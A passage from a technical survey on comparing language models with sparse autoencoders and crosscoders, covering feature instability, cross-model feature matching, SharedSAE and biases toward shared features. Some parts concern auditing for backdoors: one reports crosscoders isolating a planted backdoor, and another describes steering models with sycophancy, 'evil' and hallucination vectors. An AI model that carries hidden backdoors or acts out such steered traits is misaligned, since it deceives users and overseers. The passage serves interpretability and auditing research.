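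Splitting is harmless when reading a single dictionary, but it can mislead a comparison. Suppose model B is an exact copy of model A, and a researcher trains a separate dictionary on each. A's dictionary has one feature for the letter L, and B's has two. One-to-one matching can pair A's feature with only one of B's, so the other looks like something only B represents. Training one dictionary on several models doesn't prevent splitting. Ognev and colleagues found two features for "United" in theirs, and note that the number of features therefore overstates the number of concepts.

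Feature absorption is harder to notice. It arises when one concept always comes with another, as the word "short" always comes with the property of starting with S. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. On the token "short", the activation contains $p + c$. Two dictionaries reconstruct it exactly:

| | Decoder directions | Strengths on "short" | L1 penalty |
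|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | $p$ and $c$ | 1 and 1 | $2\lambda$ |
| With absorption | $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 and 1.41 | $1.41\lambda$ |

Training favours the second dictionary because its loss is lower. Its encoder only has to keep the S feature inactive on "short", and the row $p - c$ does this because its dot product is 1 with $p$ and 0 with $p + c$. The resulting feature seems to stand for "starts with S" but has an arbitrary gap at "short".

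Chanin and colleagues found this gap in Gemma 2 2B. A feature that was active on most tokens starting with S was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. Switching off the word's feature made the model worse at naming the first letter. Switching it off had little effect once they had removed the spelling component from its direction, so the word's feature carried the spelling information in place of the S feature. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

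In the example of the two identical models, B's dictionary might absorb the spelling of "short" while A's does not. The two S features would still match, because they have nearly the same direction. But on texts with the word "short", the feature would be active for A and inactive for B, and the researcher may conclude that B handles the spelling differently. If the feature stood for deception instead of the letter S, the researcher could mistake the same error for a safety finding.

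Using the same size and sparsity for both dictionaries makes such mismatches less likely, but it doesn't remove the effect of the seed. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence, because fewer active features and longer training make absorption worse but improve agreement between seeds.

### Random baselines

If a dictionary captures what a model has learned, it should score clearly better than one with random parts, and better on a trained model than on an untrained one. Several standard metrics don't show these differences.

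*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomized weights. A random model has learned nothing, but in many settings its features were about as easy to label as those of the trained model. The gap was wider for the smallest models. Random models' features are probably easy to label because text itself is sparse, with each word appearing only occasionally, and random layers may preserve much of that structure. These features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while later-layer features of the trained models responded to a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A good label therefore shows that a feature follows some pattern in the text, but not that the model learned that pattern.

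In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language models intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, the decoder directions were fixed at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, they could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

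These results are less damaging than they look. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so training can still change it considerably. With completely fixed directions, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one comparison, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60, which is still high for random directions. Korznikov and colleagues also observed that the directions in normal SAEs stay near their starting points during training. If this is true in general, it would help explain why different seeds give different dictionaries.

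Their other experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including the BatchTopK type that Jiralerspong and Bricken use, recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The data were simpler than real activations because the features occurred independently of each other, but features seem unlikely to be easier to recover from more complicated data.

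Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs themselves, and they did not test crosscoders. The lesson for model comparisons is that a high label score or a good reconstruction doesn't establish that a candidate feature is real.

### Stable features and ways to get more of them

Recurrence across seeds is a better test. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. For each feature, they estimated the probability that another run would contain a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These results are more favourable than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to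 match. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the features could still have high detection scores. Stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which labels did not do.

Removing stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The fourfold difference in number roughly made up for the unstable features being active less often. Unstable features tended to activate on word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

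Taken together, the unstable features of one run still covered much the same region of activation space as those of another, so they were not pure noise. Two runs can divide the same region into different features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 nearly always did. They caution that this need not explain every unstable feature in a real model. Where it does, a feature lacks a counterpart because the other dictionary represents the same information with different features.

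This should only partly reassure an auditor, because averages over ordinary text hardly reflect rare behaviours such as backdoors, and rare features are the least stable. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on Pythia 160M in which matched features had an average similarity of 0.96 in the most frequent group and 0.51 in the rarest.

Song and colleagues nevertheless argue that consistency is attainable and that researchers should make it a priority. They measure it with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with $M$ features each and decoder directions $d_i$ and $d'_j$, it is

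$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|d_i^\top d'_{\pi(i)}|}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_{\pi(i)}\rVert},$$

where $\pi$ assigns each feature in one dictionary a different partner in the other. The score is 1 if the dictionaries contain the same directions in any order. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80 on Pythia 160M. This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because an average similarity is a different quantity from the share of features that pass a strict test. It is also a favourable figure, since Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

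A theorem supports the case for consistent features. Under certain conditions, two dictionaries that reproduce the same data exactly with $k$ active features must be identical except for the order and scaling of their features. Real SAEs don't reproduce activations exactly, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Consistency also requires a suitable dictionary size. In one artificial test with twice as many dictionary features as true ones, each dictionary matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because the spare features gave each run several acceptable ways to represent the same thing.

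Other researchers have changed the training itself, usually at some cost:

- Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights. Among the living features, the share that recurred under a strict test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, but roughly 90% of the dictionary died. They suspect that simply training a smaller dictionary would have had much the same effect.
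- *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each encoder row to the matching decoder direction by fixing their dot product at 1, which leaves training fewer ways to arrive at different solutions. Agreement improved for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.
- Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, kept those that recurred most and trained the result a little further. The new dictionary was more stable and explained about as much variance as a normal one, but it required many training runs.

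The sparsity rule also affects stability, but the evidence conflicts on which rule is best. Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, but their L1 SAEs explained less of the variance. Song and colleagues tuned each type for consistency and got the best results from TopK and BatchTopK.

Features can also be useful without being canonical. Paulo and Belrose themselves regard a dictionary as a pragmatic way to divide up activation space. If a feature from one run leads a researcher to a direction that changes a model's answers when she steers with it, that effect is a fact about the model, whether or not another run would have found the direction. She should compare it with the effect of random directions, because these did so well in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test. Claims that a model lacks a feature, or that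 two models differ in a certain number of features, lack this independent support because they depend on the dictionary, and a different seed may overturn them.

### Measuring the disagreement within one model

A comparison therefore needs a baseline for how much two dictionaries of the same model differ. A researcher who trains a separate dictionary for each model can get this baseline by training at least two per model, changing only the seed. If 60% of the features match between two dictionaries of model A, and 55% match between a dictionary of A and one of B, most of the apparent difference between the models is seed noise. Because stability depends so much on frequency, the researcher should compute the baseline separately for common and rare features.

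*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) measures how far features rotate between a base model and a version that also handles images. It includes a check of this kind, retraining the second model's dictionaries with a different seed and data order. The average similarity between the two runs was 0.93, and only 0.44% of the features had their best match at another position in the dictionary. The two runs presumably had a common starting point, because features wouldn't keep their positions if the runs had started from unrelated random weights. Sharing a starting point makes the comparison more stable, but it may hide other decompositions that a fresh start would have found.

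Repeated runs are just as necessary for a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for both models. The researcher repeats the whole comparison and counts how often each candidate difference appears. If a difference appears in half of all runs, a single run has a 50% chance of missing it, while the chance that five runs all miss it is about 3%. Appearing in several runs is also evidence that a difference isn't an accident of the seed, though it could still come from an error built into the method.

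Most of these figures rely on cosine similarities, which are meaningful only within one activation space. Two models of different designs have different spaces, so a researcher who compares them with separate dictionaries needs another way to match features and has to use the same method for the baseline.

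## When a feature in one model is the same as a feature in another

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B both have residual streams of 4,096 numbers, but the hundredth number in one has no connection with the hundredth in the other, so cosine similarity can't match their features. Researchers use three other tests of whether two such models have the same feature:

- Same text: the two features are active on the same tokens, and their strengths rise and fall together.
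- Same direction: a map between the two activation spaces carries one feature's decoder direction onto the other's.
- Same effect: steering each model with its own feature changes its output in the same way.

These tests can give conflicting results, as Lindsey and colleagues found when they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. A model and its fine-tuned version have nearly the same activation space, so their directions can be compared without a map. Nearly all the features that were active on the same text in both models also had closely aligned directions, but for a few thousand, the correlation between the two directions was very low or even negative. These few thousand count as shared features under the same-text test but not under the same-direction test. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate this.

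Whether to match features by the inputs that activate them or by their effects on the output depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose two models each have a feature that is active on questions about medication, but in one it leads to advice to see a doctor and in the other to a recommended dose. An auditor can treat the two as the same feature when studying which topics the models recognise, but should not when studying how the models behave.

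### Mapping one activation space onto another

The same-direction test needs a map between the two spaces, and the simplest kind is linear. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a pair of such maps between a smaller model A and a larger model B of the same family:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = P_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = P_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow.$$

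Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' activations on the same token, the $P$s are matrices and the $b$s are offsets. Training minimises

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} = {} & \text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(h_A), h_B) + \text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(h_B), h_A) \\ & + \alpha\,\big[\text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)), h_A) + \text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)), h_B)\big],\end{aligned}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms make each map predict the other model's activations, and the terms weighted by $\alpha$ make the two maps undo each other. A decoder direction $d$ in model A then becomes $P_\uparrow d$ in model B. The offset drops out, because it shifts every activation by the same amount.

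To test the maps, Chen and colleagues ran the first layers of one model, converted the activations and let the other model finish. The table gives the resulting increase in prediction loss, relative to the model that produces the final output:

| Models | Small into large | Large into small | Small to large and back | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 27% | 17% | under 1% | 4.7% |
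| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 11% | 9.1% | under 1% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 39% | 8.3% | under 1% | 13% |

Mapping activations to the larger model and back barely changes them, while mapping them to the smaller model and back degrades them somewhat. This is partly because the activations of Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions and those of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304, so a linear map from the first to the second must discard at least 1,280 dimensions. Any feature of the larger model that lies in those dimensions has no counterpart under the map. When Chen and colleagues used the maps to convert an SAE from the 2B model to the 9B model, the converted SAE left as much as 42% of the variance unexplained.

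Transferring single directions between models had mixed success. In one experiment, the researchers took directions that make Gemma 2 2B answer in another European language, transferred them to the 9B model and steered with them. For some languages the transferred direction worked about as well as one found in the 9B model, and for others it hardly worked. Both models are from the same family, so a map between unrelated models may well do worse.

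A linear map also sends every direction in one model to a direction in the other, even if the result represents nothing there. Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted linear maps between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and used them to transfer a Llama feature labelled as floating islands. When they steered Llama with the original direction, it described itself as a floating island resort. When they steered Qwen with the mapped direction, it repeated phrases about "the user" until its sentences became incoherent, and it never mentioned islands. A same-direction test therefore requires both fitting a map and checking that the mapped direction matches a feature of the other model or has the expected effect there.

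### Matching separate dictionaries afterwards

The same-text test needs no map. A researcher can train one dictionary per model, run both models on the same text and correlate the feature strengths. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for eight pairs of models, in three steps:

1. For each feature in one dictionary, they found the feature in the other whose strengths correlated with it best.
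2. They removed pairs that responded mainly to spaces, punctuation or padding, and pairs with no word in common among the five tokens on which each was strongest.
3. They removed pairs in which several features had the same partner.

Usually about 20% of the pairs were left. Lan and colleagues then tested whether these features were arranged similarly in the two spaces. Their main measure, SVCCA, finds the directions of greatest variation in each set of decoder directions and checks how well a linear transformation can line them up. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the features at random. Groups of features for related words also often scored well. In two small Pythia models, 24 pairs of emotion features scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairings within the group. But in two generations of Gemma,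 features for countries did not score clearly above chance.

These results support a modest form of universality, the hypothesis that different models learn similar features. But they apply to only a minority of features, and the filters favour pairs that agree. The text sample was also small. For the Gemma models it was 22,500 tokens, so a feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear about twice, too rarely for a reliable correlation. The results of the same-text and same-direction tests also did not always match. Some sets of pairs had an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

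Unmatched features are hard to interpret because they may reflect the SAE's training seed rather than a difference between the models. Ognev and colleagues trained separate SAEs on four models from different families and matched each feature to its closest counterpart in another model's SAE. The median correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds. The gap suggests that differences between the models matter as well as the seed, although the same-model figure comes from a single pair of seeds.

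*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists several other matching rules, including one-to-one assignment and optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution of activations would have to move to become another. The paper also notes that crosscoders avoid the matching problem by tying the dictionaries together from the start.

### Lining up the tokens

Whether researchers match dictionaries after training or train a single shared one, they need pairs of activations that belong to the same piece of text. Lan and colleagues got these pairs by comparing only models that split text into tokens the same way. Models from different companies rarely split text the same way. For example, one may treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9".

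Jiralerspong and Bricken's solution is to read both token sequences in parallel and compare the text they spell out:

1. The algorithm compares "1989" with "198". They differ.
2. It adds the next token to whichever side has the shorter text, which gives "198" and "9".
3. Both sides now spell "1989", so it stores one activation from each model, taken at the last token: "1989" in the first model and "9" in the second.

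The last token is the natural choice because attention heads can read earlier tokens, so the activation on "9" can represent all of "1989". Jiralerspong and Bricken say they hope it does. The method discards the activation on "198", so it would miss any difference between the models that showed up only there.

In a test on 1,000 texts, the algorithm completely aligned 99.2% of them for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It completely aligned 99.1% for the other pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek had trained further. Most of the failures were chats containing unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks, emoji or box-drawing symbols. When the algorithm can't continue, it keeps what it has already aligned.

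Ognev and colleagues extended the procedure to four models at once. In 93% of cases the match was trivial because each model had a single token. Only 9 of about 11,500 stretches of text failed to align fully. Two of those contained 17-digit strings, and the other seven contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, which some tokenizers split in the middle of a character. The texts were English web pages that only occasionally quoted other scripts, so a comparison of how two models handle Khmer would presumably lose much more text.

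### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in October 2024, first to follow features through the layers of one model and then to compare models. It reads the activations of both models, $h^A$ and $h^B$, and computes a single list of feature strengths:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^A_{\text{enc}} h^A + W^B_{\text{enc}} h^B + b_{\text{enc}}\right).$$

Each model has its own decoder, which turns the same list back into that model's activation:

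$$\hat h^A = W^A_{\text{dec}} f + b^A_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \hat h^B = W^B_{\text{dec}} f + b^B_{\text{dec}}.$$

If $d^A_i$ and $d^B_i$ are the decoder directions of feature $i$ in the two models, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^A - \hat h^A \rVert^2 + \lVert h^B - \hat h^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d^A_i \rVert + \lVert d^B_i \rVert \right).$$

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to compare snapshots of one model taken during training. It summarises how a crosscoder differs from an ordinary SAE. Each source of activations has its own encoder and decoder weights, while the reconstruction loss and sparsity penalty cover all sources. Separately trained SAEs each have features specific to the activations they were trained on, so they cannot by themselves show which concepts two models share.

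The features are comparable because the two models share one list, $f$. Feature 7 has the same strength on a given token for both models, so the same-text test is built into the design. Its directions in the two models can differ, and the two activation spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

For example, suppose model A has two dimensions and model B has three, and a feature has the directions $d^A = (1, 0)$ and $d^B = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose also that the encoder gives half weight to each model and the offsets are zero. If both models represent the concept with strength 2 on a token, their activations are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1.2, 1.6)$. Each model contributes 1 to the sum, so $f = 2$ and both reconstructions are exact. If only model A represents the concept, $h^B$ is zero and $f = 1$. The reconstructions are then $(1, 0)$ for model A, which should be $(2, 0)$, and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$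 for model B, which should be zero. The squared error is 1 in each model. A crosscoder can therefore reconstruct both models well with one shared feature when they agree, but when they disagree it must either reconstruct them less accurately or use another feature for the difference.

Weighting the penalty by decoder length stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors. Ordinary SAEs prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. Here the lengths can differ between models, and their ratio, the relative decoder norm, indicates which model a feature mainly serves. Adding the two lengths also keeps the penalty from favouring shared features over separate ones. At strength 1, one feature with length 1 in both models adds $2\lambda$ to the loss, the same as two separate features with length 1 in one model each. If the penalty used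 the length of the combined vector instead, the shared feature would add only $1.41\lambda$, and training would favour it even where the models differ.

Training still somewhat favors shared features, because a shared feature takes up one place in the dictionary instead of two. If one model's activations are much longer than the other's, its errors dominate the loss and its encoder's output dominates the sum. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore rescale both models' activations to the same median length. They also average the two encoders' outputs and replace the ReLU and its penalty with BatchTopK.

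A crosscoder can span several layers of several models, which helps when nobody knows which layers correspond. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size and examined which layers tended to share features. Early layers of all three models formed one group and late layers another. The middle layers formed two groups, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. They describe this as a preliminary hint that larger models develop new kinds of representation in their middle layers.

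### Carrying persona vectors from Llama to Qwen

If a crosscoder's shared features correspond across two models, they should also be able to translate directions the crosscoder was never trained on from one model to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with persona vectors for sycophancy, evil and hallucination, all found in Llama. Persona vectors are directions for character traits. Researchers find them without a feature dictionary, by comparing a model's activations when it displays a trait with those when it does not.

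For each persona vector $v^A$, they selected the ten shared features whose Llama directions had the highest cosine similarity to it. They then averaged the Qwen directions of the same ten features, using the similarities as weights:

$$v^B = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\, d^B_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d^A_i, v^A).$$

Finally, they scaled the result to the length of the original vector and steered Qwen with it.

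The sycophancy vector made both Llama and Qwen flattering and agreeable, and the hallucination vector made both invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama dark and nihilistic but Qwen manipulative and predatory, so the general tendency was similar in both models but its expression differed.

None of these vectors was the same as a single feature the crosscoder had learned. The closest feature had a cosine similarity of 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. The ten features behind the evil vector have labels that fit it, such as sadistic behaviour, manipulation and attempts to get around a model's safety training. Those behind the hallucination vector are stranger, and include formal writing, corporate language, numbered lists, the colons in structured data and satirical news about fictional events. A confident, official style may be part of how these models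 make things up, or the labels may not describe accurately what the features do.

The test is good because it measures effects and uses directions from outside the crosscoder, but the evidence is thin. It consists of example answers for three traits, with no ratings and no comparison with ten randomly chosen shared features. The test also uses averages of ten features, and an average can work even if some of those features are badly matched.

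### SharedSAE

An ordinary crosscoder needs the activations of both models to compute feature strengths, so it can't identify the features one model would activate by itself. Ognev and colleagues' SharedSAE (September 2026) removes this limitation. They trained it on four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, which all use different tokenizers. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active on each token.

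Each model $m$ has its own encoder, which computes a full list of strengths $a_m$. The models then choose the active features together by a vote:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right).$$

Dividing each list by its length gives every model the same weight. This matters because typical activation lengths differed between the models by a factor of about a thousand. When Ognev and colleagues left out the division in a trial run, Gemma accounted for 93% of the vote. The division affects only the choice of features. Each model's decoder still reconstructs its activations from that model's own strengths for the chosen features.

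Training also uses model dropout, in which half of the time one randomly selected model determines the features for all four. Without it, Gemma's reconstructions were poor whenever Gemma alone determined the features, scoring 0.155 instead of 0.727 in an early version. Training also includes cross-reconstruction, which requires each model's feature strengths, after an adjustment for scale, to reproduce the activations of the other three models as well, so that a feature's number refers to the same content in all four.

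When features were selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average. Four SAEs trained separately, one for each model, explained 83.1%, so the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much.

Ognev and colleagues can add a new model later by freezing the dictionary and training only an encoder, a decoder and offsets for that model, so existing features and their descriptions don't change. Training reconstructs the new model's activations from features that are selected half of the time by the original models, on the same text, and half of the time by the new model. To test this, they left out each of the four models in turn and added it afterwards. On average, the added model reached 97.9% of the explained variance of its own separate SAE. Qwen3.5 2B, which replaces most of its attention layers with a different mechanism, reached 97.2%. A linear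 map from the new model into one of the old ones did far worse, at 69% for Gemma.

### When each model selects its features alone

A crosscoder is trained jointly on both models and has one list of strengths, so its features are active on the same tokens in both models whether or not the models agree. Training discourages pairing unrelated features because that makes the reconstruction worse, as in the example above. But suppose one model has a feature for Paris and the other has one for France. The two concepts often occur together, so a crosscoder could merge them without making the reconstruction much worse, and the merged feature would look shared.

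SharedSAE makes it possible to check, because each encoder can select features from its own model's activations without seeing the others. Ognev and colleagues computed how strongly each feature's strengths correlated between models, first with joint selection and then with each model selecting alone. They did the same for SPARC, an earlier method for shared dictionaries that also selects features jointly:

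| Dictionary | Median correlation, joint selection | Median correlation, each model alone |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | not applicable | 0.43 |

The objection is right about SPARC. Under joint selection, SPARC looks better than SharedSAE, but most of the agreement between models disappears when features are selected separately for each model. The loss is mainly in rare features. On a core of about 7,600 frequently used features, Gemma still correlated with the other models at 0.74 to 0.77.

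SharedSAE's correlation falls too, but it is still 1.8 times the matched SAEs' correlation and about equal to the 0.77 for two SAEs of a single model. On a typical token, all four models independently selected 59 of the same 128 features, where chance would give about 3. In the same test on Wikipedia, which the dictionary had not been trained on, the median correlation was 0.72.

Independent selection doesn't fully answer the objection, because the encoders were trained to agree. When Ognev and colleagues removed cross-reconstruction from an early version, the median correlation dropped from 0.87 to 0.70, so some of the agreement comes from the training objective. They also built three artificial models from 512 known concepts, which a shared dictionary recovered as well as separate dictionaries did. Forced sharing therefore need not lose concepts that the models have in common. This test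 doesn't show whether it would wrongly merge distinct concepts, such as Paris and France.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result with a different design. Small adapters first convert each model's activations to a common format, and a single SAE then breaks them into 32 features per token, without any input identifying the source model. For any two of the four models used in training, 59% to 61% of the features selected for at least one model on the same text were selected for both, or about 24 of each model's 32. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. Here too, training had already aligned the models, this time through the adapters.

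These correlations show that a linear encoder can detect the same thing in each model's activations, but the models may still do different things with it. For each of 90 features, Ognev and colleagues had a separate description written from each model's examples, and in 88 cases all four descriptions named the same concept. The features' effects agreed much less. When the researchers injected each of 280 features into every model and listed the 30 tokens whose probability rose most, the overlap between two models' lists was 0.19 for a typical feature, compared with zero for mismatched features. This understates the agreement somewhat, because translations don't count as matches. A feature for geological layers, for example, promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

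Steering gave similar results. Features for broad topics, such as geology or religion, pushed several models towards the same subject, while steering with random features at the same strength did almost nothing. Features for month names and for the years in citations pass the same-text test easily, but they only detect those words. Steering with them did not make any model write the words at any strength.

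## When a feature belongs to one model only

The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of a crosscoder feature's decoder directions in the two models. For feature $i$ and model A, it is

$$R^A_i = \frac{\lVert d^A_i \rVert}{\lVert d^A_i \rVert + \lVert d^B_i \rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that the feature helps to reconstruct only model A, 0 means only model B, and 0.5 means that it contributes equally to both. Here are three features from a crosscoder for a model A with two dimensions and a model B with three:

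| Feature | Direction in A | Direction in B | Lengths | $R^A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 0.9) | (0.06, 0.08, 0) | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | (0.36, 0.48) | (0, 0.84, 1.12) | 0.6 and 1.4 | 0.3 |

Feature 1 is clearly shared. Whether the other two are exclusive depends on the cut-off, which varies widely between papers. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, call a feature exclusive only if its value is above 0.95 or below 0.05, so the shorter direction can be at most about 5% as long as the longer one. By that rule none of the three features is exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken use 0.8 and 0.2 in their tests on artificial data, which allows up to 25% and makes feature 2 exclusive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*,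 use a slightly different formula, with a cut-off equivalent to 20%. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, allow up to 60%, which would make feature 3 exclusive too. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) estimates its cut-off from the distribution of the values. Counts of exclusive features from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

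### Why training favours shared features

Crosscoder training is biased towards shared features, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain with a calculation. A shared feature adds two decoder lengths to the sparsity penalty, so its penalty is twice as large as an exclusive feature's, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in two models. Suppose a feature reduces a model's squared error by 1 whenever it is active, and adds 0.4 to the penalty for each model that has it. An exclusive feature then lowers the loss by 0.6 and a shared feature by 1.2.

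Both features are worth having, and a large enough dictionary would include both. Real dictionaries are too small for everything a language model represents, so some features are left out, and these tend to be the exclusive ones. In this example, an exclusive feature can match a shared one only if it is active on twice as many tokens, for example by responding to several unrelated things.

BatchTopK has no penalty on decoder lengths, but it has the same bias toward shared features because it ranks each feature by its strength multiplied by the sum of its two decoder lengths. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total. BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive feature that reduces one model's error by 1.0, even though the exclusive feature is more useful to that model.

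Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw the expected effect when they compared a base model, similar to but smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, with a version of it fine-tuned only to be helpful. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to passages that seemed unrelated to each other. This makes auditing difficult because the exclusive features, which auditors most want to understand, are the hardest to interpret.

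To test the explanation, they built artificial activations from known concepts. With 450 concepts and room for 4,096 features, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 700 concepts and room for 1,024 features, the exclusive ones were active more often, as in the real models. Jiralerspong and Bricken found another sign of the bias in their own artificial data, where crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones.

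### Equal numbers on both sides

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found nearly the same number of exclusive features in each of the two models they compared. When they compared a base model with a fine-tuned assistant, both models' interpretable exclusive features included some for chatbot behaviour. These similarities are suspicious because there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning should remove about as many features as it adds, let alone features of the same kind.

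They did not find a definite cause. In their artificial data, the number of exclusive features on each side followed the true proportions, so the crosscoder's loss doesn't seem to force the numbers to be equal. They also suspected that the training text contained too many chat transcripts. Removing them cut the number of exclusive features by about 20% but left the split between the two sides just as even.

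A more promising explanation is that both models have the same concept but activate it in slightly different contexts. For example, the base model might represent an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model's version also depends on what the user asked. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated this with artificial concepts that sometimes appeared in only one of the two models. Concepts that rarely appeared in both at once became exclusive features, split equally between the models. If real models behave this way, many "exclusive" features mark a change in when a model uses a concept that both models have.

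Not every crosscoder finds similar numbers of exclusive features in the two models it compares. Minder and colleagues examined one that another team had trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and counted 265 features exclusive to the chat model but 98 exclusive to the base model.

### Designated shared features

If exclusive features are dense because shared ones take most of the places, it should help to give the shared material a cheap place of its own. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features for this purpose. Each of these designated shared features has the same decoder direction in both models and a reduced sparsity penalty:

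$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \lVert h^m - \hat h^m \rVert^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert d_i \rVert + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \left( \lVert d^A_i \rVert + \lVert d^B_i \rVert \right).$$

$S$ is the set of designated features, and $F$ contains all the others. The ratio $\lambda_s/\lambda_f$ is between 0.1 and 0.2. Because the penalty also counts the common direction only once, the penalty on a designated feature is between a twentieth and a tenth of that on an ordinary shared feature of the same length. Designated features can be active very often and represent much of what the models have in common.

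With this change, exclusive features were active about as often as shared features had been before. Most had a single recognisable meaning, such as tool use or chatbot behaviour. In a comparison involving a model with a planted backdoor, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, so competition for places probably doesn't cause the symmetry. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and they judged the improvement in meaning by reading features rather than scoring them.

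*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* also forces 6% of the features in its dictionary to be shared. This makes the exclusive features easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether they are really exclusive.

### Shrinkage and decoupling

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both models have the concept. In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the penalty weakens features as it does in an ordinary SAE. But when one feature is active, the penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the feature's contribution to each model separately, so a small contribution can disappear.

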